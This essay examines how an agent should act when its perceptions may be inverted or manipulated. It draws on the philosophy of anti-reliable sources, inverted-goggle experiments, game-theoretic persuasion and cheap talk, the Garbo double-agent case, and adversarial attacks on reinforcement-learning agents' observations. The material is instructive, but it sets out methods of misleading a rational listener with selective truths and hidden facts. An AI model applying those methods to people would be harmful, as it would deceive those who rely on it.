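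Suppose an object could be any of ten colours and the agent asks of each colour whether the object is that colour. A picture that shows the wrong colour gives two wrong answers, one about the colour it shows and one about the real colour, and is right about the other eight. Reversing all ten answers would make the agent right about only two colours and imply that the object is nine colours at once. In general, a picture that is always wrong about which of n options holds is right on n − 2 of the n yes-or-no questions, so it is wrong on all of them only when n = 2.

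Piovarchy argues that people can't be anti-reliable on every question. Suppose that refugees commit somewhat less crime than other people, and that white nationalists believe they commit more. If you ask white nationalists whether refugees commit more crime, they say yes, and reversing their answer gives you the truth. If you ask whether refugees commit the same amount, they correctly say no, and reversing their answer gives you a falsehood. To be wrong on both questions, they would have to believe that refugees commit more crime and also the same amount. So you need to know which question to ask before you can use their errors, and Piovarchy thinks that anyone who knows this probably knows the answer already.

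However, the argument does not rule out a picture that is coherent but thoroughly misleading, such as a photographic negative, which shows dark things as light and light things as dark. Reversing such a picture has to match how it was made. We can recover every shade in a negative by swapping light and dark, but we would leave the shapes alone because the negative shows them correctly.

An agent that knows only that the picture is false can do much less, because it knows that at least one detail is wrong but not that every detail is. Ten yes-or-no details allow 1,024 possible pictures. If these are equally likely beforehand, ruling out one gives the agent about 0.0014 bits of information, while knowing that all ten details are wrong would give it 10 bits.

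A deceiver usually has good reason to keep most of the details true. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who picks up a pebble from the driveway and tells a geologist that it came from a beach. The geologist may be able to tell from the stone that it didn't, because facts are connected and a false claim tends to conflict with the facts related to it. The more a deceiver changes, the more related facts he has to fake. The used-car dealer warms the engine but shows the buyer the car's real colour and number of doors. If she reversed everything she saw, most of her conclusions would be false.

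### Being wrong every time is hard

On questions with two possible answers, a source has to be wrong more than half the time before reversing its answers helps. Piovarchy argues that we tend to think such sources are common because we confuse two kinds of test. Someone who knows nothing will score close to zero on open questions, such as who the current president is, but about 50% on true-or-false questions. We see people fail open questions and imagine that they would do equally badly on true-or-false ones.

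LessWrong's *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a short summary of Yudkowsky's idea, likewise notes that random answers to true-or-false questions are right half the time, so you can't find the truth by simply negating the conclusions of faulty reasoning. Yudkowsky compares this to a car with a broken engine, which won't drive backwards at 200 miles an hour no matter how badly the engine is broken.

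A person would need to know as much about a coin to be wrong about every toss as to be right about every toss. Likewise, the walker's inverted eye has to distinguish sound bridges from broken ones as well as a normal eye does, and then swap the two signals. Fog, tiredness and fever ordinarily weaken the connection between the signal and the state of the bridge instead, which pushes her eye's accuracy towards one half but not below it.

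Piovarchy concludes that when we do find an anti-reliable source, a reliable one is usually hidden behind it. He imagines Charles, a university security guard who attends scientists' talks for work, thinks the scientists are conspirators, and believes the opposite of whatever they say. If you can't get into the talks, you can learn some science by reversing Charles's opinions. But you are learning from the scientists, and you wouldn't need Charles if you could hear them yourself.

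In another of his cases, a left-leaning Australian knows little about the candidates for the US Supreme Court but takes Donald Trump's choice of one as evidence that she would dislike that judge. Neither of them need be mistaken, since Trump may be good at predicting how judges will rule but want different rulings than she does. Similarly, the used-car dealer can steer buyers towards a bad car every time only if he knows which cars are bad. A deliberate deceiver with good information is therefore one of the likelier causes of consistent error, although he may also foresee that his victims will reverse what he shows them.

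Piovarchy claims that anti-reliability is rare in people. It seems less rare in equipment, because someone can easily connect a working sensor to its display the wrong way round. This still fits his explanation, since the sensor has to work. An agent that thinks its eye is always wrong should therefore be able to say which part still detects the truth and which part reverses the signal. If it can't, its eye is more likely to be unreliable than anti-reliable.

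### Evidence from people who are usually wrong

Joshua Blanchard, whom Piovarchy is arguing against, is less dismissive of reversal. In *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company* (2023), he says that people are too relaxed about sharing beliefs with bad company. In his example, someone who favours accepting more refugees comes to believe that refugees commit more crime than citizens, and then meets a white nationalist who believes it too. Blanchard says this agreement might be evidence that the belief is false, or that a faulty process produced it. He also raises two moral worries, that the belief may be connected to a vice and that the believer may have overlooked what it implies.

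The philosopher Neil Levy largely agrees and suggests asking whether a belief is connected to the faults of the person who holds it. Osama bin Laden presumably believed that the sky was blue, but this had nothing to do with his being a terrorist, so his believing it gives nobody a reason to doubt it. A white nationalist's opinion of refugees, however, expresses his racism, so Levy thinks that someone who shares that opinion has some reason to suspect a similar bias in himself.

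Piovarchy replies that the reason for doubt is usually the disagreement of unprejudiced people. To know that almost everyone who holds a belief is prejudiced, you must also know that most unprejudiced people reject it, which is already a good reason to doubt it. He also thinks it would be odd if the number of bad believers counted, because you could then become more certain that aliens don't exist by meeting more people at an alien conspiracy convention.

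He does accept that agreement can sometimes reveal a fault in one's own thinking. If you believe that none of your friends like you, and you know that depression often produces this belief, you should be less confident until you have ruled out depression. But you don't need to doubt that the apple in front of you is red just because people under a red lamp also see red apples. The cases differ because depression is fairly common among people like you, while hidden red lamps are rare where you look at apples. An agent that suspects its senses are deceiving it can likewise ask how often that kind of deception happens to agents in its situation.

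Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the essay that gave the LessWrong summary its title. He writes that flying-saucer cults are embarrassing but aren't evidence against aliens unless aliens would suppress such cults. If people believe something for terrible reasons, we should treat their belief as no evidence either way.

A reply on the same forum, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, says this is too strong. It gives the example of two respected archaeologists, both Mormon. One claims to have found that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. The claims sound equally unlikely, but the second deserves more attention, because Mormons already have a religious reason to believe the first. If you then learned that many Mormons also believed the second claim for religious reasons, you would become less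 confident in it.

By Bayes's rule, the effect of the archaeologist's claim on your credence depends on how much more likely she would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose you start with a credence of 1% in the Australian connection and think she would be twenty times as likely to assert it if it were true. Her paper then raises your credence to about 17%. If you learn that she would have asserted it either way, the ratio drops to one and your credence returns to 1%. Her claim would lower your credence below 1% only if she were less likely to make it if it were true than if it were false.

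The reply accepts this limit and says that reversed stupidity can never lower an idea's probability below its prior. A commenter points out that a pathological liar could be an exception, because her claims might be false often enough to be evidence for the opposite. The reply and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both hold that bad reasons can make a claim worthless as evidence, and neither thinks that bad reasons alone make its opposite likely.

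When you discover a fault in a perception, you usually go back to what you believed before you looked. If you learn that a shop has a red lamp over its apples, you lose your reason to think they are red without gaining a reason to think they are green.

### When the suspicion may be wrong

If an agent at the bridge had an inverted eye, it could safely reverse what it saw, because the bridge has only two states. But it has to decide whether to reverse before it knows whether its eye is inverted.

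Trusting the eye gains 4.5 on average if the eye is normal and loses 4.5 if it is inverted, so the expected utility of trusting it is 4.5(1 − d) − 4.5d, or 4.5(1 − 2d). Reversing means crossing only when the bridge looks broken, and its expected utility is −4.5(1 − 2d).

| Probability of inversion (d) | Trust the eye | Reverse it | Ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0 |
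| 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Reversing a perception is better than trusting it only if d, the probability that it is inverted, is greater than 1/2. Even an agent that thinks there is a 40% chance that its eye is inverted should still cross when the bridge looks sound.

The comparison becomes less favourable to reversal if "something is wrong with my eye" can also mean that the eye is merely useless. An eye with q = 1/2 earns 0 on average whether the agent trusts it or reverses it. Trusting then has an expected utility of 4.5 times the probability that the eye is normal minus the probability that it is inverted. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its eye has failed, made up of 85% for a useless eye and 5% for an inverted one, and gives the remaining 10% to a normal eye. Trusting earns 4.5 × 0.05, which is about 0.2, and reversing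 loses the same amount. So an agent that is nearly certain its eye has failed may still do slightly better by following it. Before it reverses, it needs to think that inversion is more likely than normal sight, and being confident that something is wrong doesn't establish this. (An agent that believes its own judgement is inverted, and not only its eye, faces a further problem, because it used that judgement to reach the belief.)

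### Learning to act with inverted vision

Psychologists have given people inverted vision for days at a time to see whether they could cope. George Stratton of the University of California did this first, on himself, in the 1890s. He put lenses in a short tube over one eye so that everything looked upside down and swapped left to right. In his longest experiment he wore the device for seven days and covered his eyes at night. Sachse, Beermann and colleagues (2017) report in *The world is upside down* that at first he saw furniture hanging in the air and taps dripping upwards. He reached for things and missed. Towards the end he had moments of upright vision. Stratton wrote in *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image* that on the seventh day he paced the room and felt more at home in the scene than before.

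Theodor Erismann and his student Ivo Kohler ran a much longer series of experiments at the University of Innsbruck, using mirrors and prisms. Sachse and colleagues report that people who wore goggles that turned the world upside down typically went through three phases. For the first three days they made constant mistakes, such as holding a cup upside down to be filled or stepping over a ceiling lamp that appeared to be on the floor. By the fifth day, things they had seen upside down turned upright when they traced the shapes with their hands. From the sixth day they reported that everything looked upright all the time, and they acted correctly. Participants rode bicycles and went on ski tours. Kohler wore reversing spectacles day and night for 124 days, from November 1946 to March 1947. When people took their goggles off, the world looked upside down again, but only for a few minutes.

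In a replication in Frankfurt in the late 1990s, four men in their twenties wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. As in earlier experiments, they learned to get around. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and later they rode bicycles and found their way around a crowded department store. But none of them ever said that the world looked upright. Most of them also kept judging whether shaded shapes were bumps or hollows as if the picture were still upside down, and brain scans showed no flip in the visual cortex's map of the visual field. Fine movements stayed slow, and copying a model in building bricks still took twice as long as usual on the last day. The researchers suspected that earlier subjects had reinterpreted an inverted image without ever seeing it the right way up.

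In *Through the inverting glass*, Degenaar (2014) describes wearing glasses that swapped left and right. He traces the dispute about what wearers see to the metaphor of a "visual image" that either stays inverted or turns back, and thinks a closer analysis of how seeing and moving are connected can resolve it. For someone who has to act, the fact that these subjects could find the door handle matters more than how the world looked to them.

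To do this, the subjects had to learn a single rule connecting where a thing appeared to where their hand had to go, and they learned it by reaching, missing and trying again. None of them did it by negating each thing they saw. The goggles changed where things appeared but not what was there, so someone who saw a red cup near the ceiling should still have believed that there was a red cup.

The people in the goggles also needed other information to compare their vision with, which they got from touch, balance, and memories of how things used to look. In a newsletter about the brain and the mind, Travis asks what would happen if vision were your only sense, or if all your senses were inverted at once. You would have nothing to compare your vision with, so you probably couldn't tell that anything had changed. Actively moving around also mattered. Travis cites experiments from the 1960s in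 which people who were moved passively adapted little or not at all.

Learning can fail even with feedback. In experiments on cats whose eyes had been rotated in their sockets, neither kittens nor adults learned to correct for the change, and within a few days they had almost stopped using their sight.

The walker at the bridge is in a worse position than the people in Innsbruck. They could spill water for three days while they learned, but if she learns by crossing, her first mistake may kill her. They also knew they were wearing goggles, and the goggles inverted everything the same way throughout. If someone had secretly turned the lenses around whenever a wearer began to cope, each correction he had learned would have sent his hand the wrong way.

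## A deceiver who adapts to the agent's policy

Suppose the walker's eyes work perfectly, but an enemy controls how the bridge looks to her. He knows whether the bridge is sound. He also knows her *policy*, the rule she uses to decide what to do based on what she sees, and if she changes it, he changes his deception to match.

### The bridge as a zero-sum game

In a *zero-sum* game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. Here the enemy gains 10 if she crosses a broken bridge and loses 10 if she crosses a sound one. If he knows that she trusts her eye, he makes every broken bridge look sound and every sound bridge look broken. She crosses the broken ones, losing 10 each time, and waits at the sound ones, getting nothing. Half of all bridges are broken, so she gets −5 on average. If he knows that she reverses what she sees, he always shows her the truth. She again crosses only the broken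 bridges and gets −5 on average.

| Her policy | He tells the truth | He lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the eye | +5 | −5 |
| Reverse it | −5 | +5 |
| Ignore it and wait | 0 | 0 |

The deceiver has a similar problem, because the agent could exploit any habit she discovered in him. As with an eye that may be inverted, she would gain by trusting what she saw if he lied less than half the time, and by reversing it if he lied more. His best fixed policy is therefore to lie half the time, so that she learns nothing about the bridge from what she sees. He doesn't have to lie at random, because if he makes every bridge look sound, he is still lying half the time and she learns just as little.

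She can secure 0 without knowing anything about his policy, by ignoring what she sees and waiting. No policy guarantees her more, since he can always hold her to 0 by lying half the time. So in this game ignoring her senses is the right thing to do. (She could also toss a hidden coin to choose between trusting and reversing, which averages 0 as well, but then she would sometimes fall in the river.)

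Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that if one player sends messages to another whose interests are exactly opposed to his, every equilibrium leaves both players as well off as they would be if the messages were meaningless. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. This result is consistent with Good's theorem, because a signal that the agent knows is right only half the time has zero value to her, not negative value.

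The argument for ignoring the deceiver depends on three assumptions: the agent has only one source of information, their interests are wholly opposed, and nothing limits his lying. If she has a stick that he can't tamper with, she can act on what she learns by using it. Wholly opposed interests and unlimited lying are also strong assumptions, and most deceivers don't satisfy both.

### A limit on lies

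Suppose the enemy has to be truthful at least 70% of the time, perhaps because he can't get to the bridge every night. Trusting then gives her at least 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 on average, however he divides his lies between sound and broken bridges. Any guarantee above 50% makes trusting better than ignoring, even though he still wants her to fall and knows exactly what she will do.

However, this assumes that every crossing matters equally. Suppose she has ten crossings, seven over ditches, where she gains or loses 1, and three over ravines, where she gains or loses 10. If he tells the truth at the ditches and lies at the ravines, he is truthful 70% of the time. If she trusts him, she gains 0.5 on average at each ditch and loses 5 on average at each ravine, for a total of −11.5. To be safe at ravines, she needs a limit on how often he lies there.

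### A deceiver who wants one particular act

Most people who manipulate what others believe don't want to ruin them. A used-car dealer wants to sell the car, and would be just as happy if it turned out to be a good one. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* how much someone like the dealer can gain from a listener who reasons perfectly and knows what the dealer is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 1/2. She starts with a credence of 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full result honestly.

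With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. But the prosecutor does better with an investigation that always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also gives it for three out of seven innocent ones. For every 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
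| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants with the result "guilty" are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

To get this, the prosecutor has to reveal some of the truth. If he had arranged for every defendant to look guilty, the judge would have ignored the result and acquitted everyone. So he lets 40 innocent defendants be cleared, and the judge can be certain that those 40 are innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that whenever the listener does what the manipulator least wants, she is certain that it is the right choice.

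But she gains nothing from this truth. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), as many as if she had acquitted everyone without listening. The prosecutor reveals only as much of the truth as he needs to change her decisions, and he gets all the benefit.

He can be this precise only because he knows her starting credence. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is and knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If this prosecutor aims for a credence of exactly 1/2 and the judge's starting credence is slightly lower than he thinks, she will acquit everyone. If he plays safe by clearing 50 innocent defendants when he could have cleared only 40, the judge decides 80 cases out of 100 correctly. A listener therefore benefits when a manipulator is unsure how much it takes to convince her.

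The example also depends on the law that requires the prosecutor to report the result truthfully. Wolitzky notes that when a sender can say anything without penalty and always wants the same one of two acts, no equilibrium conveys any information. If the judge convicted whenever the prosecutor said "guilty", the prosecutor would say it about everyone. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines cases in between, where an official source follows its announced procedure only with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message its leader wants, and the audience can't tell which has happened. If the prosecutor's laboratory works this way, and it ignores its procedure and reports what he wants more than three times in seven, more than 30 of the 70 innocent defendants will get the result "guilty" even if the laboratory is otherwise perfect, so the judge should acquit everyone. Below that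 level, the prosecutor can still get 60% of defendants convicted, but only by making the announced procedure more accurate.

### Shared interests and the cost of lying

In game theory, *cheap talk* means messages that take no effort or resources to send and don't commit the sender to anything. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides' interests only partly align in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

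Suppose a repairer has inspected the bridge and knows what share of its planks needs replacing. The walker thinks every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and she wants to replace exactly the right share. The repairer sells planks, so he would like her to replace ten percentage points more than needed. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the share she replaces and the share that person prefers. If she believed any exact figure he gave, he would add ten points to it. If she learned to subtract ten, he would add twenty. So she can't rely on an exact figure from him.

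She can rely on a vaguer statement. Suppose he says only whether the share is below or above 30%. She replaces 15% if he says "below" and 65% if he says "above", the middle of each range. When the true share is exactly 30%, he wants her to replace 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so he has no preference between them. When the share is lower he prefers 15%, and when it is higher he prefers 65%, so he has no reason to lie. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

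How many ranges he can distinguish depends on how closely his interests match hers. If he wanted only two extra points, he could credibly distinguish up to five ranges, and if he wanted 25 or more, he could convey nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that when the sender commits in advance, bringing the two sides' interests closer can instead reduce how much he reveals.

Liars usually have some reason to hold back, though. A liar may face a penalty if he is caught, he may have to spend time forging evidence, and many people dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such deterrents to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that the sender almost always exaggerates. The receiver isn't fooled on average, because she expects this and marks his claims down. But he can't stop exaggerating, because she would mark an honest figure down too. When the true value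 is low, she can work it out from his claim. When it is high, the claims reach the maximum, since nobody can say that more than all of the planks need replacing, and she can't tell the worst cases apart. As the deterrents get stronger, the claims get closer to the truth.

A penalty for lying helps the walker even against her enemy. Suppose each lie carries a penalty of 4 for him, in the same units as his other gains and losses. If she always crosses when the bridge looks sound, a lie gains him 10 before the penalty, so he still lies. But if he knows that she crosses only 39% of the time when it looks sound, and never when it looks broken, a lie gains him only 3.9 on average, less than the penalty. He tells the truth, and she earns 0.39 × 5, or 1.95, where ignoring him would have earned 0. She does best by trusting him as much as she can without making it worthwhile for him to lie. If the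 penalty were more than 10, she could trust him completely.

### Deceiving with true statements

A deceiver for whom lying is too risky may still choose which truths to show. In the LessWrong post *Deception by cherry picking*, a coin lands heads 1/3 of the time, but you know only that the rate is either 1/3 or 2/3. Someone tosses it 2,000 times and shows you 100 of the tosses, of which 70 are heads. If you took them for a random sample, Bayes's rule would lead you to favour 2/3 by about a trillion to one. Once you know that he chose the tosses, the sample is no evidence for either rate, because 2,000 tosses of either coin would contain more than enough heads and tails for him to produce it.

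The post adds that if the 100 tosses were consecutive, 70 heads would be strong evidence against the 1/3 coin, even if you suspected a trick. There are only 1,901 stretches of 100 consecutive tosses, and the chance that the 1/3 coin would give 70 or more heads in any of them is less than one in a billion. The post suggests, without proof, that there should be a general rule of subtracting the length of the shortest description of the data from the evidence it seems to provide. Seventy heads in 100 seem to provide 40 bits of evidence. Specifying where a consecutive stretch begins takes only about 11 bits, which leaves 29, while specifying an arbitrary 100 of the 2,000 tosses takes more than 500, which leaves nothing.

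*Algorithms of Deception!*, another post on the forum, describes two ways to mislead people with accurate reports. A source produces the numbers 1 to 4, and 4 comes up only one time in sixteen. One reporter passes on every 4 but only a fifth of the other numbers, so a listener who takes his reports at face value thinks that 4 comes up a quarter of the time. Another reports every number but calls both 1 and 4 "one or four". The listener splits these reports evenly between 1 and 4 and puts the frequency of 4 at 28%. If she found out what the first reporter was doing, she could correct for it by counting each report of another number five times, but she couldn't correct for the second, because he gives the same report for a 1 as for a 4.

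*Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2019) proves that hiding facts can distort beliefs as badly as lying. In its model, an attacker sees all the facts and hides some of them from an observer, who uses the rest to predict what will happen. The observer uses Bayes's rule correctly but doesn't realise that anyone chose what to hide.

The proof works roughly as follows. Imagine a bridge with 1,000 bolts that will collapse if even one is cracked. Each bolt has a 0.7% chance of being cracked, so about seven are. Before she looks, the walker should be 99.9% sure that the bridge is broken. The enemy smears mud over only the seven cracked bolts. She sees 993 good bolts and seven muddy ones, assumes that the mud is there by chance, and gives each muddy bolt the usual 0.7% chance of being cracked. Her credence that the bridge is broken falls to about 5%. With more bolts,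 each proportionally less likely to be cracked, the enemy can push her credence as close to zero as he likes, although everything she sees is true.

Estornell and colleagues show that, if P is not equal to NP (a famous conjecture in computer science), no efficient method can always find a set of facts to hide that is close to the most misleading one. This gives the agent only limited protection. The problem is easy when each prediction depends on the facts in a simple linear way, and approximate methods did well in their experiments on a somewhat harder case. A deceiver also doesn't need the most misleading set if another is misleading enough.

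The walker wrongly assumed that the mud was there by chance. If she had known that the enemy chose where to put it, she would have taken every muddy bolt to be cracked. Kartik describes older models in which a sender can keep silent but can't lie, and in which listeners who reason this way learn the whole truth. Suppose buyers ask car dealers for service records. A dealer whose car has a perfect record will show it. Buyers then assume that any dealer who shows nothing has a worse record, so the dealer with the next-best record shows his too, and so on down to the worst. But this works only if buyers know that the dealers have records.

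### How Garbo won German trust

A deceiver's lies only work if he is believed, and sometimes he has to tell the truth to be believed. Juan Pujol García, a Spanish double agent codenamed Garbo, reported to German intelligence during the Second World War while working for MI5, the British security service. According to the University of Houston, he invented 27 informants and sent the Germans hundreds of small pieces of information that seemed to fit together, leaving them to work out the larger picture.

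Much of what Garbo told the Germans was true. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes a report sent before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. One of his invented informants had supposedly seen a convoy of troopships and warships leave the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter carried a postmark from well before the landings, and the Germans were delighted with it even though MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to give any warning.

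MI5 did the same before the Normandy landings. HistoryNet reports that MI5's double agent Garbo had his German contacts stand by for an urgent message. In the early hours of 6 June 1944, he told them that the invasion was taking place in Normandy, which they were already starting to learn from their own forces. Later that day he told them that Normandy was a diversion and that more invasions would follow. On 9 June he sent a longer message, which the Germans rushed up the chain of command. *Garbo MI5's most extraordinary double agent*, an article by the publisher Thames & Hudson that draws on the MI5 files, calls his intervention that day critical in convincing the Germans that the main landing was still to come, in the Pas-de-Calais. But HistoryNet says it isn't easy to separate the double agents' contribution from other causes.

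If Garbo had always lied, the Germans could have ignored him or done the opposite of what he suggested. He had to report some truths to be believed, so MI5 sent them too late to use. Anyone who checked his reports against events would have found many of them right, even though he lied when the stakes were high. The Germans could have judged his reliability better by how much they would have gained from acting on each report when it arrived. They would have gained nothing from his report on the convoy.

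### Learning agents whose observations someone alters

Computer scientists have studied what happens when someone alters the observations of a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (Zhang and Zhu, 2020) applies fixed distortions to such an agent's observations. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world whose state it can't see directly. In one test, the agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. It can listen before choosing, and what it hears normally points to the tiger's door 85% of the time. The reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door and −20 for opening the tiger's door. Zhang and Zhu made the sounds less accurate, but the agent kept updating its beliefs as if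 they were still right 85% of the time.

| Accuracy of what the agent hears | Correct choices in 1,000 runs | Average number of listens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% (undistorted) | 895 | 1.33 |
| 60% | 623 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 488 | 5.20 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.28 |

Reversed sounds did the most harm. The agent heard nothing contradictory, so it listened about once and then opened the wrong door. With random sounds it listened far more often, and in some runs it still hadn't chosen a door after 50 steps. Zhang and Zhu attribute this to contradictory sounds, which kept moving its beliefs back toward even odds. Contradictions can't fully explain the delay, because two sounds that are each 60% accurate contradict each other 48% of the time, barely less than the 50% for random sounds. The agent trained separately under each distortion, so it may have learned to put off choosing when the sounds were random.

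In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied an adversary that leaves the real state alone but changes what the agent observes, within set limits, in whatever way most harms the agent's policy. They proved that an unpredictable policy can sometimes do better than any predictable one, and that there may be no optimal policy.

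A version of the bridge with no option to wait shows why. Suppose that exactly one of two bridges is sound, the agent must cross one, and the adversary can make either look like the sound one. An agent that trusts its eye always gets −10. An agent that always goes left gets +10 if the left bridge is sound and −10 if the right one is. An agent that tosses a coin averages 0 either way, and no predictable policy does at least that well in both cases. Zhang and colleagues call a policy optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy in every state. The coin toss doesn't meet that standard, because always going left does better when the left bridge is sound and always going right does better when the right one is. No other policy here meets it either. The lack of an optimal policy is less worrying for an agent that has credences about which bridge is sound, since it can choose the policy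 with the highest expected utility.

Zhang and colleagues also found a limit on how much the adversary can take from an agent:

loss ≤ α × D

D is the largest change the adversary can cause in the agent's action probabilities, and α depends on the size of the rewards and on how much the agent cares about the future. If the agent ignores its observations, D is 0 and the adversary can't hurt it, but it also can't learn anything from them. The researchers trained agents to keep D small without going that far. Across ten test environments, including Atari games, this made the agents much more resistant to strong attacks, and in several environments they also did better when nobody was attacking. But for an agent that values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, α is so large that the formula's limit is useful only if D is below about one percentage point.

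They didn't give a method for finding the best policy against the best adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposed a method in which the agent and a learning adversary take turns training against each other. Later work has found more cases with no optimal policy. *What Is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* shows that the problem also arises when several agents act together. In a worked example from *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), an agent can be in either of two states, and one of two sets of rules governs its world. If the agent is certain which set applies, one policy is best in both states. If it gives the two sets probabilities of 30% and 70%, or 50% each, the best policy for one state is no longer the best for the other.

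Researchers have responded by seeking less than an optimal policy or by assuming a weaker adversary. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) concerns guarantees of an agent's minimum performance whatever the adversary shows it, like the +2 the walker can count on when her enemy must be truthful 70% of the time. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning With Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) considers adversaries who can alter an observation but not what it essentially shows. Such an enemy could change the colour of the planks but couldn't make a broken bridge look sound, so the walker could trust her eyes about whether to cross.

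## Comparing channels that disagree

An enemy who can make the bridge look however he likes may not control the walker's other channels of information. She could tap the planks, or ask somebody else to look. If two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but she may not know which. A third channel can break the tie, unless whatever misleads one of the others also misleads it.

### Majority voting

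Suppose the walker meets two honest strangers at the bridge. All three have normal eyes, which are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent given the state of the bridge. If she goes by the majority, she is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong. The probability that all three are right is 0.95³, or 0.857, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 0.135. The majority is therefore right 99.3% of the time.

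Inverted eyes change this quickly:

| Inverted eyes among the three | How often the majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% |

If one eye is inverted, the two normal ones usually outvote it, and the majority is right 90.7% of the time. That is worse than the 95% she would get from one normal eye, so if she knew that her own eye was normal and one of the strangers' was inverted, she would do better to ignore both strangers. If two eyes are inverted, the majority is wrong 90.7% of the time, and if she knew this, she could reverse its verdict and be right that often. But if she doesn't know whether the inverted eyes are the minority or the majority, she doesn't know whether to accept the verdict or reverse it.

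If each person has a separate one-in-five chance of inversion, each is right 77% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 87% of the time, and a majority of eleven 98%.

A simple vote gives every channel equal weight, even though they often aren't equally reliable. The walker's stick, which is right 90% of the time, is more reliable than any one of these doubtful eyes. If two such eyes indicate that the bridge is sound and the stick indicates that it is broken, Bayes's rule gives her a credence of 55% that it is sound, which isn't high enough to make crossing very attractive.

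### Why fewer than half may be corrupt

Engineers face a similar problem in power grids and chemical plants, where an attacker may take over some of the sensors. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi model an operator who knows how the plant behaves but not which sensors are compromised, and an attacker who can make those sensors show anything. They prove that the operator can be sure of recovering the plant's true state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. For almost all systems of the kind they study, this condition is also sufficient. In those systems, an operator with five or six sensors can tolerate at most two corrupt ones.

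The proof constructs two different states that produce identical signals. Suppose four witnesses have seen the bridge, and the enemy may have bribed up to two of them. Anna and Ben say it is sound, and Carl and Dora say it is broken. The enemy may have bribed Carl and Dora to lie about a sound bridge, or Anna and Ben to lie about a broken one. The walker hears the same four statements in both cases, so no method of weighing them can be right in both. With a fifth witness and still at most two bribed, she could trust the majority, since at least three witnesses would be honest and would agree. If the enemy controls more than half of the witnesses, believing the minority won't reliably work either, because he can tell his witnesses to be truthful whenever he expects her to do that.

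Counting all the channels can overstate how safe she is. The exact condition in Fawzi and colleagues is that any two states must differ in what they would make more than 2k sensors show, where k is the number the attacker controls. Imagine a bridge with eleven sensors, only three of which respond to a crack in the far pier. An enemy who controls two of those three can hide the crack, although he controls far fewer than half of the eleven. Taking several measurements over time can help, because a sensor that shows only position will also reveal speed if the operator reads it twice. But the benefit stops once the number of measurements reaches the number of quantities that make up the state. (The model assumes that the attacker keeps the same sensors throughout.)

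The operator can estimate the true state by finding the smallest set of corrupt sensors that would explain all the readings. This generally takes far too long to compute for a large system, so Fawzi and colleagues also study a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies but sometimes corrects fewer errors. If every sensor measures the same quantity, the slow method gives the most common reading and the fast one gives the median. Both are much safer than an average. If four bathroom scales show 70 kilograms and a corrupt one shows 900, the average is 236, but the median and the most common reading are both 70.

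### Questioning one source many times

The same symmetry limits what the walker can learn by questioning one person repeatedly. Suppose an informant may lie in up to k of his answers. If she asks him 2k times whether the bridge is sound, he can say yes k times and no k times, and either answer could be true. If she asks once more, the majority answer must be true.

When there are more than two possibilities, she can do better than repeat herself. The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam independently invented a game about this. *Propositional dynamic logic for searching games with errors* (2014) describes Ulam's version, in which someone thinks of a number between one and a million. If he always tells the truth, you can find it with 20 yes-or-no questions, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If he may lie once, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer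 would need 60 questions. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) gives a method that needs only 25.

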